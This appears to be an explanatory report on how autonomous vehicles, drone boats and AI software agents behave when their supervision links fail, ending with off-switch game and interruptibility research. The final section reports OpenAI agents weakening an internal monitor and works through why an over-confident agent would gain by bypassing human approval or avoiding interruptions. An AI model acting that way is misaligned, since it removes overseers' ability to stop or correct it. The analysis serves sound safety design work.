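The only official explanation so far is a preliminary one from the police, who cited a "system failure". In early April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

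One unofficial explanation is that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop where they were and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, presents this as the conclusion of a preliminary inquiry whose final report was due by the end of May. Carscoops (2026) attributes the same claim to an unnamed source.

The other is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, considered this more likely than a fault in the driving software (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). One passenger also heard an automated message in the car citing a "network issue". In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that a break in communications had triggered the cars' programmed response of stopping in place, but it named no source.

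The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the cars lost their link, the main fault was a fallback that stopped them in traffic all over the city, and each car needed a better way to reach the roadside on its own. If engineers sent a stop order, the link worked as designed, and the fault was that one instruction could reach so many moving cars without a check on where they would stop. In that case, a better network would not have helped and might have delivered the order to more cars.

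#### What the regulators did

In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, and Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan. Four government bodies summoned eight companies and told them to inspect their own systems. On 14 April, three ministries ordered local authorities to run checks too (Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026)). Companies that already had permits could keep running their existing fleets elsewhere.

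The industry-wide review ended in late June and some cities then resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By early August, people could order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts away from the busiest central roads. New national rules are also coming, including a proposed standard that would require a car to cope by itself when remote help fails.

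Regulators may know much more about the cause than they have published. But other companies and cities have had to decide, without knowing what the fault was, whether their own fleets share it.

### The Navy boats that lost Starlink

The US Navy was testing uncrewed boats off California in August 2025 when the Starlink satellite network failed worldwide. The outage left two dozen boats drifting and stopped the test for almost an hour. Jeans (2026) reported the incident in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, citing internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. Officials realised that the network was a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops everything that depends on it.

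Having 24 boats offered no protection, because they all relied on the same network. If each boat had independently lost its link 1 per cent of the time, the chance of all 24 being out of contact at once would have been 1 in 10⁴⁸. With a shared network, that chance equals the chance of the network failing.

A network can also run short of capacity without failing. In April 2025, during Navy tests with several boats and flying drones, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling them all used so much data. The Navy's safety report also attributed the problems to radios and network equipment from two other suppliers. If 24 boats each send live video at 5 megabits per second, they need 120 megabits per second in total. When a whole fleet calls for help and sends video at once, the requests may queue in the network before any of them reaches a person.

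Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute, told Jeans that the benefits of a cheap service available almost everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. That view is reasonable for a test in open water, where a boat can usually drift for an hour without much harm. It is harder to defend for boats in a busy shipping lane or a battle, unless they can operate safely without the network.

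### Why the help disappears when machines need it

In each case, one event affected many machines and the help they relied on. The San Francisco blackout caused hundreds of cars to send queries, which occupied all the people who could answer them. In Wuhan, whichever explanation is correct, the stoppage left a hundred groups of passengers stranded and led to a surge of calls. The Starlink outage cut the boats off from their operators just when the boats needed instructions.

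These are common-cause failures. If each car in a fleet of 800 made one 30-second request an hour, about seven requests would be in progress at a time. If the requests were independent, the chance of 30 or more being in progress at a given moment would be less than one in a billion. When 100 cars stop together, a designer should therefore look for a shared cause.

Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a situation that confuses one will probably confuse the next. They often use the same mobile networks, map service and login server, and they depend on the same staff. Human drivers also get confused at dark traffic lights, but they don't all respond the same way or call the same 70 people for help.

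A company's average response rate can therefore look excellent even if most of its unanswered requests come from one city on one evening, when ambulances most need clear roads.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies six remedies to the earlier example, in which 70 agents face 14,200 requests an hour and can answer 8,400.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Staff keep up if each of the 800 cars asks no more than once every 7.7 minutes | The cars must handle more by themselves |
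| Priority queue | Urgent requests get prompt answers | The backlog still grows by 5,800 an hour |
| Surge staff | 49 more agents can match the demand | They may arrive too late |
| Early suspension | Parking 387 of the 800 cars brings demand within capacity | Passengers lose their transport |
| Second provider | None, because the links still work | It may share a hidden cause with the first |
| Staggered fallbacks | Fewer cars stop in the same place at the same time | Some cars must operate longer without help |

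#### Fewer requests

Reducing requests should come first, because it is the only remedy that also helps when the link has failed. Many of the confirmations Waymo's cars requested probably added little, because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. A company can find such requests by searching its records for questions where staff almost always give the answer the car proposed.

A message telling the whole fleet about a power outage also depends on the link, so it would be safer if a car could infer the outage itself after passing several dark signals in a row. A fleet-wide message can also spread a mistake. If it wrongly makes every car drive less cautiously at junctions, the whole fleet faces a collision risk instead of a delay. The message should therefore cover a limited area, expire after a set time and leave each car's collision avoidance unchanged.

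An agent can also answer several cars at once. If five robotaxis are waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out, the agent can tell all five to treat it as a four-way stop, and each can then check when it is safe to go. If every blackout request came from a group of five, the 12,000 requests an hour would need only 2,400 answers, well within what the staff could handle.

#### Priority and extra staff

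A priority queue lets agents answer the most urgent requests first, though it does not increase the total number they can answer. If a tenth of requests are urgent, they take up about 17 per cent of the agents' time, so agents can answer them almost immediately even while the backlog of other requests grows. A car stopped on tram tracks or in front of a fire station should go ahead of one stopped beside the kerb.

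However, the car may not detect that it is in the way, even when a firefighter beside it can see that it is. The hotline for first responders therefore needs its own staff, who stay on it when requests from cars increase. Once a firefighter reports a blocked street, the centre should be able to put every car on that street at the front of the queue for remote help.

Extra staff help only if they start soon enough. If the company doubles its agents to 140 after 30 minutes, 2,900 requests will already be waiting. The team can then handle 2,600 more requests an hour than arrive, so it needs another 67 minutes to clear the backlog. Off-duty agents who live in the blackout area may have no power or internet at home. Waymo's four centres, two in the United States and two in the Philippines, protect it against losing one building or region, but they add capacity only if agents are free to work there.

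Cars that need a street crew wait in a second queue. If ten crews had to retrieve 62 cars and each job took 45 minutes, clearing them all would take more than five hours. More remote agents would shorten that time only if they could get some of the cars moving again.

#### Suspending the service early

The San Francisco case supports Koopman's call for earlier suspension, but a company can't suspend service "as soon as" trouble begins unless it has decided beforehand what counts as trouble. In the example, managers would have less than 90 seconds before cars began to wait too long. The centre's software should therefore start the first step automatically when the expected wait passes a limit, and let people reverse that step if the alarm was false.

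The operator could first refuse new trips in the affected area, then park cars without passengers. Cars with passengers could finish short journeys if their route was open. A suspension works only if the cars can find parking places without asking for help; otherwise, the order to park creates another wave of requests.

Stopping a fleet also removes transport that people may need. San Francisco's rail services ran a reduced timetable during the blackout, so some people had few other ways to travel. If a city depends on robotaxis, withdrawing all of them in an emergency could leave people stranded or unable to evacuate. Parking about half the fleet early could preserve more transport than waiting until all of it has to stop.

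#### A second provider that fails separately

A second communications provider would have helped little in San Francisco, where the queue was at the centre, but it could have kept the Navy's boats in contact. It is hard to find one that won't fail along with the first, because two mobile companies may rent space on the same masts, and two data centres may use the same login service.

As with paired sensors, even a small overlap in failures matters. If two networks are each down for 0.1 per cent of the time and one failure in 20 affects both, they are down together for about 26 minutes a year, probably during a blackout or storm. A designer should ask each provider about its masts, cables, power supply and control software, then switch off one network at a time to see what stops working.

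A satellite link and a mobile link make a better pair than two mobile networks on the same masts. Buildings often block satellite signals in cities, so a van there should rely on the satellite link only for short messages, such as the address of a parking place.

#### Staggered fallbacks

If every van in a city loses its link and heads for the nearest lay-by, the first few will fill it and the rest may block the road. Vans can avoid this if each has a different list of stopping places, or if those already close to a safe place pull in first while others continue a little longer. Permissions can also expire at slightly different times, perhaps between 8 and 12 minutes after the last renewal instead of all at 10. The shortest permission must still outlast ordinary outages, and the longest must not allow more unsupervised driving than the designer has judged safe.

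Instructions from the centre also need to be staggered. If the report about Baidu's engineers is correct, a rule requiring any new command to go first to a few parked cars and then to small groups could have prevented most of the Wuhan stoppage. Skipping those steps may sometimes be justified for an emergency order to stop every van, but not for collecting data.

The centre can also be overloaded when the link returns. Suppose 1,000 vans have pulled over and each needs an agent's approval to continue. With 12 agents and 30 seconds per approval, the last van waits about 42 minutes. The vans should first report their positions in short messages, sent at random times, and send video only when an agent is ready for it. The agents can then start with the vans blocking a road and leave those in car parks until last.

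## Testing link loss and judging the evidence

Even with sensible timers, fallbacks and staffing levels, a van may surprise its makers the first time the link fails. Before approving it, a reviewer needs to see what the van does when testers deliberately break the link, and to know how much those tests can prove.

### A test sequence

Testers can start in simulation, move to a closed track, and then use public roads with a safety driver on board. On the track and the road, they should interrupt the signal itself, because telling the software to act as if the link had failed doesn't test whether it can detect a failure.

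If the van uses two networks, testers should also switch off each one separately. A respondent to the Civil Aviation Authority's drone consultation suggested logging which link is active throughout a test. Otherwise, one link may carry all the traffic and testers may learn nothing about the backup.

Every test needs four measurements:

- Time to detect runs from the interruption until the van starts its fallback.
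- Distance travelled runs from where the van was at the interruption to where it stops.
- Final state covers where the van is, what it is blocking and whether it can move again.
- Time to recover runs from the link's return until normal operation resumes.

A separate recorder should take these measurements, because the van's own log will not include a record of any failure the van did not detect. The table shows which measurement to examine most closely in each test.

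| Test | How to run it | Key measurement | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cut | Cut the link in every operating state, and while control passes to or from a person | Distance travelled | The van leaves the space its remote driver kept clear |
| Added delay | Raise the round-trip delay in steps from 0.1 to 2 seconds | Time to detect | The van keeps obeying steering commands at full speed |
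| Burst loss | Interrupt the link for slightly less and slightly more than each time limit | Time to recover | The van repeatedly starts to pull over and then drives on |
| One-way loss | Block messages to the van, then messages from it | Time to detect, at both ends | The centre's screen looks normal while stop orders fail to arrive |
| Stale commands | Hold back an order to move and deliver it 20 seconds later | Distance travelled after delivery | The van obeys the order |
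| Loss with another fault | Cut the link and disable satellite navigation, a camera or the main computer | Final state | The fallback needs the part that failed |
| Loss across the fleet | Cut off every van in a district, then reconnect them all | Time for the last van to recover | Vans block each other or an ambulance |

A test can include a dangerous run even when the average result looks safe. In the earlier roadworks example, a van at 10 km/h with a half-second timer stops within about 2 metres and has 3 metres clear ahead. If one run in 50 takes 1.1 seconds to detect the link loss, the van travels 3.6 metres in that run, beyond the clear space, but the average detection time is only 0.51 seconds. The reviewer should ask for the worst run, and for limits that the company wrote down before the test.

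The test report also needs to describe the vehicle's final state. Brettin and colleagues point out that the main industry standard for driving automation gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. They also argue that a stop made without analysing the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the report records every stationary van as in a minimal risk condition, the reviewer cannot tell a good stop from a bad one.

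Testing with burst loss can expose a flaw that a clean cut cannot. If the van declares a loss only after five missed heartbeats in a row, a link that repeatedly drops four heartbeats and delivers one never counts as lost, even though 80 per cent of the heartbeats are missing. The van needs a second rule, such as declaring a loss when fewer than half of the last 50 heartbeats have arrived.

Testers can't try every combination of faults. Testing link loss in five operating states, with each of eight other faults, already takes 40 combinations. It makes sense to begin with faults that could share a cause with the loss of the link. Jamming that cuts the link can also block satellite navigation, a power cut can also darken traffic lights, and a collision can break both an antenna and a camera.

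Nobody can safely cut the remote links to 1,000 vans on public roads, so a fleet test has to combine simulation with drills. Testers might send the remote centre a simulated surge of 14,200 requests an hour, without warning the staff, and measure how long urgent requests wait. The drill should continue until every simulated van has restarted.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the van has a chance p of a bad result in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a bad result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05,

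upper bound ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. A van that fails one time in 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. Any failures raise the bound.

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6,300 |

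A 1 per cent failure rate may be far too high for a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 vans each drive ten hours a day and lose their link once every 100 driving hours. The fleet then has 100 link losses a day, and at a 1 per cent failure rate, one fallback fails every day. To support a claim of one failure a year, testers would need about 110,000 trials without a failure.

Dividing the trials among operating states weakens the evidence for each one. If testers spread 300 trials equally over five states, each state gets 60, and the bound for each is about 5 per cent.

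The trials may also not be independent. If testers run 300 trials at ten junctions, and the layout of the junction largely determines the result, they have learned about ten junctions. The bound for a new junction is then about 26 per cent. Requests during a blackout have the same problem, because thousands of them may depend on one event. A company that has handled three blackouts well can rule out only a failure rate above 63 per cent for the next one. (With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

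Mileage requirements have similar limits. California requires a company to complete 50,000 miles (80,000 km) of autonomous driving in the state with a test driver before it can apply to test ordinary-sized cars without one. If no dangerous link failure occurs in that distance, the upper bound on the failure rate is still one per 16,700 miles. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 3,700 dangerous link failures over those miles.

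Testers can learn more from each trial by choosing hard cases. If the van passes 300 trials on wet roads with another vehicle close behind, its failure rate in ordinary conditions is probably well below 1 per cent. The reviewer has to check that these cases are harder for the van than ordinary conditions. Simulation can add many thousands of trials, but an error in the simulated brakes or traffic will affect all of them.

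### What a safety case must show

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For each function that uses the link, the argument must show either that safety does not depend on the link working, or that measurements taken when the link was needed justify relying on it.

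#### Safety without the link

To show that the van's safety does not depend on the link, the company should explain what happens if the link fails at the worst moment and never returns. Testers can look for hidden dependencies by cutting every outside connection for an hour while the van drives on a track. Even a van that no longer needs remote advice may stop because it can't reach a map service or renew a software licence.

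Brettin and colleagues favour this kind of argument because they consider it almost impossible to guarantee a reliable enough connection. But even a van with an excellent fallback may make a mistake that only someone outside can detect, as the DART spacecraft did. The safety case should therefore also state how long the van may continue without contact, and which mistakes nobody could correct in that time.

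#### Relying on the link

To justify relying on the link, the company needs to measure the whole exchange, from the van's request to a usable answer. Suppose staff answered 99.5 per cent of a year's 100,000 requests in time and missed the other 500. If 400 of those came during a blackout in which the vans made 600 requests, the answer rate was only 33 per cent when the vans most needed help. For the rest of the year it was 99.9 per cent. These figures are invented, but a real company could break down its own records the same way.

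This argument can work for a function such as entering a closed street, where a missing answer only causes a delay. It is much weaker where a missing answer could kill someone, because blackouts and earthquakes are too rare to provide many independent observations.

In either case, the reviewer should ask to see failed trials and what the company changed after them. A record with no failures may mean the tests were too easy. California's regulator may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, which helps if its own staff lack the knowledge to challenge it.

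### What regulators ask

#### California

California adopted its current rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. They require a company's safety case to give the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and its remote assistants, and to describe how the company tested its operations at those latencies. Companies seeking a driverless permit must therefore give the regulator the kind of figures that Aurora and Tesla withheld from Senator Markey.

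To test without a driver, a company must certify that it uses a redundant communications network to monitor the vehicle and the link continuously. It must describe the backups and onboard abilities that remain if the link fails or degrades. A reviewer should still check that the networks fail independently.

Remote assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. If May Mobility's staff can only make suggestions, as its letter to the senator implies, the company would have to add a stop control to use them in California.

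The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials telephone or use a voice device on the vehicle. Officials can also send a geofencing message naming an area that vehicles must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply.

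A van travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.7 km in two minutes, and a van that has lost its link will not receive the direction. A reviewer should therefore measure the time until the last reachable van acknowledges the direction, and ask what the unreachable vans will do.

The 30-second limit applies to answering emergency officials, but the provisions on remote assistants don't limit how long assistants can take to answer the vehicles. Companies must instead explain how they decide how many assistants to have available.

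Companies must also report "immobilizations". The State Assembly's paper notes that the regulator previously learned of these only from social media and news reports. Each report must state how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several vehicles stopped at once. But a stop in a traffic lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it away. Under that definition, the San Francisco blackout might have produced only about 64 reports, for the cars that crews and first responders moved, although more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for at least two minutes. A reviewer should also ask for records of stops that ended when a remote answer arrived.

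Before these rules, the regulator could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now reduce a company's fleet, area or operating hours, so it can respond to a weak test result without closing the whole service.

#### Germany

Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), Germany's remote-driving ordinance, is in force until 30 November 2030. It sets a numerical limit of 0.2 seconds on the combined delay of the picture and the command. If the delay is longer, the remote driver must slow to

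current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds.

The vehicle then travels no farther during the delay than it would have at its original speed with a 0.2-second delay. With a 0.25-second delay, a driver going 50 km/h must slow to 40. If the delay continues, the system recalculates from the new speed, giving 32 and then about 26 km/h. Remote driving may never exceed 80 km/h.

The German measure of delay stops when the command reaches the steering or brake mechanism, so it leaves out the time the mechanism takes to respond. In the Luxembourg prototype, that response took 270 of the total 499 milliseconds. Under the ordinance, the car's delay would count as about 228 milliseconds, and the car would have to slow from 50 to about 44 km/h. A vehicle with a reported delay of "200 milliseconds" under these rules may therefore take much longer than that to respond.

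The vehicle must detect a lost connection by itself and reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. Authorities must check this under real conditions in the area where the vehicle will operate, and decide whether places with poor coverage, such as tunnels, are suitable. If a lost connection has stopped the vehicle, remote driving may resume only once someone has identified and fixed the cause. If the operator changes the remote-driving system, the vehicle must stay off public roads until the federal vehicle authority agrees to the change.

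The ordinance also requires the vehicle to store data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after each lost connection, and the operator to send these data to the authority without delay. Ten seconds may not reach back to the start of a long silence, but the vehicle also records latency and bandwidth for the whole remote drive. By contrast, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision. That recorder would not help explain why a van stopped in a bad place without hitting anything.

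#### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a regulation on automated driving built around a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and real-world trials that the system drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026).

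The regulation gives reviewers little guidance on the link. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* reports that the UN working group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the topics the original version did not address.

UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after its adoption. However, the regulation does not bind countries that object, or that say they will not apply it from the starting date (United Nations, 2026), so a reviewer has to check its status in each country where the van will drive.

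#### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The United States has not yet published Part 108, its final rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and that the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December.

According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, the August 2025 proposal would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links, and to get FAA approval for the areas where they fly. A senior transport official said in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that the final version would closely match what was already public. The proposal is therefore a useful guide for designers, though reviewers can't treat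 it as law.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority is drafting guidance on the logs that operators should keep to show that a link met its requirements for latency, integrity, availability and continuity. It currently requires no supporting evidence of link performance at its two lowest risk levels. It planned to consult on lost-link policy later in 2026.

#### Should there be a fixed latency limit?

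Germany's ordinance is the only one of these adopted rules with a numerical latency limit, and it covers remote driving but not remote assistance. A single limit gives every company the same target and is easy to check. One respondent to the British consultation proposed instead that each designer state what its aircraft needs and that the regulator assess the designer against that.

For remote driving, a numerical limit on delay is justified because delay affects steering directly, and Germany's lower speeds allow for some variation. For remote assistance, it would be better to limit how old the picture may be when the van acts on the remote assistant's answer.

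None of these adopted rules specifies how many link-loss trials are enough. A reviewer has to work that out from the size of the fleet, how often links fail and how much harm a bad fallback could do.

### A checklist for reviewers

If a company can't provide the evidence for one operating state, the reviewer may still be able to approve the others. For example, the van might be approved to drive itself on mapped streets but not to enter roadworks under remote control.

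| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Which functions need the link? | For each one, the time allowed and the harm if no answer comes |
| How old can information be when the van acts on it? | The 99th-percentile delay on the roads it will use, including the person's response |
| When does the van declare the link lost? | A time limit for each function, with burst-loss and one-way tests |
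| What does it do next? | The worst stopping distance and final position in each operating state |
| Does the fallback survive another fault? | Tests of faults that share a cause with link loss |
| What limits the van when nobody can reach it? | An independent monitor, and the longest time it may continue |
| Can someone forge or replay an order? | Attack tests, and the share of genuine stop orders that fail |
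| Do the backup links fail separately? | Tests with each network off, and details of shared masts and power |
| Who answers when a whole district calls? | An unannounced surge drill, and answer rates from past emergencies |
| What happens when the link returns? | Stale-command tests, and the time for the last van to recover |
| How strong is the test record? | Independent trials, failures and the upper bound for each state |
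| Has anything changed since the tests? | Software versions, new areas, fleet size and current legal requirements |

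## Applying the same steps to AI software agents

An AI software agent can send emails, change code and move files. Its supervision link usually consists of approval prompts, activity monitoring, credentials that people can revoke, and a stop command. Credentials that lapse unless someone renews them are a form of expiring permission.

Suppose the company that runs the delivery van has an agent move 10,000 customer records to a new database. The agent copies five records a second, then deletes each one from the old database. If a supervisor takes a minute to notice a mistake and stop the job, the agent moves another 300 records in that time. Designers can measure the delay in stopping an agent by the number of actions it completes, as they measure the van's delay in metres. Limiting the agent to one record a second would reduce the 300 to 60. Small risks also add up quickly at the higher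 speed. If each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one of 1,000 actions does harm is 63 per cent.

An agent may also be able to affect the systems that supervise it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The monitor should run, and its logs should be stored, under accounts the agent cannot change, just as a rocket's safety unit runs separately from its guidance system.

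### Stopping halfway through a task

If the supervisor stops the agent after 4,000 records, neither database is complete. The agent can avoid this by copying all the records first and deleting the originals only after a person has checked the new database and approved the deletion. The old database then stays complete even if the supervisor stops the agent partway through copying.

Some steps are dangerous to interrupt even briefly. Database engineers group such steps into a transaction, which the database carries out completely or not at all. A stop command could give the agent, say, two seconds to finish its current transaction before separate software cuts it off.

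Undoing earlier work should be a separate decision from stopping. If the agent responded to a stop order by deleting the 4,000 records it had copied, it would be taking 4,000 new actions, and staff might already be using some of those records. One of the tests Microsoft has drafted for its own models requires a model to stop a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

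A stop command also has to reach everything the agent has started, such as scheduled jobs and other agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) formalizes this by requiring every sub-agent to meet the same safety conditions as the agent that created it. Revoking the main agent's credentials achieves little if its sub-agents have their own.

### The off-switch game

A machine built to achieve a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. The machine in the paper aims to benefit a person but is uncertain how much a proposed action is worth to them. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

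For illustration, suppose the action has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.2 chance of being worth −30, and switching off is worth 0.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2.
- Asking a well-informed person is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, because the person vetoes the action whenever it would do harm.

Asking is better by 6, the average harm the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine's estimate leaves some chance that the action is good and some chance that it is bad.

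The proof works because the person's choice carries information about the action. Lightning could also switch the machine off, but it would strike good and bad actions alike. For a machine whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, the advantage of asking is

σ²s − |μ|c,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the estimate. The first term grows with s, which measures how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The second contains c, the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the person's choices have nothing to do with the action's value, s is zero and asking can only lose.

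### When nobody can answer

*The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the model. The original game is the special case in which a request always triggers human oversight. A broken link removes that guarantee. The calculation below, which is not from either paper, extends the original game to a person who may be out of reach.

Let q be the chance of an answer. If the agent stops when no answer comes, asking is worth 8q. Acting without asking is worth 2, so asking is better when q exceeds 0.25. The earlier formula for when a machine should ask gives the same threshold. If the agent goes ahead when no answer comes, asking is worth 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q, which is never less than 2.

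| Chance of an answer | Value if silence means stop | Value if silence means go | Chance of the −30 outcome if silence means go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.5 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 20% |

Going ahead has the higher average outcome whenever an answer is uncertain, and asking first has no downside in this model. But if the link is cut, there is no veto and so no protection from the −30 outcome. The University of Southern California's meeting assistants went wrong under a similar rule.

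The higher average also depends on an estimate that may be wrong. Acting without approval is worthwhile only if the action has more than a 0.75 chance of being good, and the agent estimates 0.8. If the true chance is 0.7, acting without approval is worth −2. With q at 0.5, stopping on silence is then worth 3.5, and going ahead is worth 2.5. The agent should therefore stop on silence whenever an action could do serious, irreversible harm, even where the averages favour going ahead.

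Asking is rarely free in practice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one cost for each question and another for each human correction. In its simple off-switch case, asking pays only if

chance of a correction × (harm prevented − cost of correcting) > cost of asking.

If, for illustration, a question counts as a loss of 1 and a correction as a loss of 5, the left-hand side in the example is 0.2 × 25, or 5, so the agent should ask. If only one action in 100 were harmful, the left-hand side would be 0.25, and the agent should not ask. But an agent that took 1,000 such actions without asking would do harm about ten times. A reviewer that takes less effort to consult, or one question about the whole plan, may then be better than 1,000 separate questions.

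### Mistaken people and over-confident machines

The first objection to the off-switch game is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that it would be irresponsible to give a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car. They model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this assumption, and that of a normal distribution, typically unrealistic. It works out the machine's best choice for any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

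Recent evidence suggests that human approval can be very unreliable. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. They rejected about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

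In the example, a person who allows every good action but catches only 13.6 per cent of bad ones raises the value of asking from 2 to 2.8, compared with 8 for perfect review. If silence means stop, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of an answer exceeds 0.71, compared with 0.25 for perfect review. A reviewer that allows every good action and catches 89 per cent of bad ones raises the value to 7.3.

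Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the number of commands caught by only six, to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment, where they may have taken less care than programmers protecting their own files. The experiment measured missed dangers but not how often the automated check blocked something harmless. Still, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which is consistent with people clicking without reading. They reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Some of that difference may be due to weaker plans rather than closer reading, but it supports asking people fewer and larger questions.

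Another objection is that an agent would be hardest to correct when it is confident but badly wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.999 chance that an action is good. By its own estimate, acting without asking is worth 9.96, and a perfect veto adds only 0.03. If it also expects the person to block 1 per cent of good actions by mistake, asking is worth about 9.89, so the calculation favours bypassing the person even if the 0.999 estimate is badly wrong.

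The rule for silence also matters here. If the over-confident agent may proceed when it receives no reply, it scores slightly better with a broken link than with a working one, which is a bad incentive for software that can affect its own supervision. If it must stop instead, it gains nothing from a broken link. It still gains by acting without asking, so the approval requirement has to be enforced outside the agent. Making an agent less confident is not a complete solution, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an under-confident one will be ineffective.

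The person may also know less than the agent, or know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to this situation. A supervisor who sees only the request "delete old records" cannot tell whether the copies of those records are complete. The request should include the evidence needed to judge it, preferably collected by a separate program.

Finally, the original game has one action, and the machine's only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another way to learn what the person wants might disable the switch, collect that information and then decide for itself.

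### Learning from interruptions

Some machines learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. If being interrupted reduces such a machine's reward, it may learn to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) set out conditions under which a machine learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery through the left aisle and 8 through the right, but staff turn it back from the left aisle half the time, for no points. Sarsa, a common learning method, values each step using the action that follows it, even one that staff impose, so it would value the left aisle at about 5 and learn to avoid it. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if a different one is taken, so it would still value the left aisle at 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that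 Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

People can interrupt a machine only where its supervision link works, so a robot that learned to avoid interruptions might come to prefer places with poor coverage. Safe interruptibility prevents the robot from learning to avoid interruptions during training, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should stop when the link fails.

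### What coding agents do without approval

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents how much Claude Code may do without asking. In Manual mode, it can read files but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. If nobody is there to approve an action, work pauses. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

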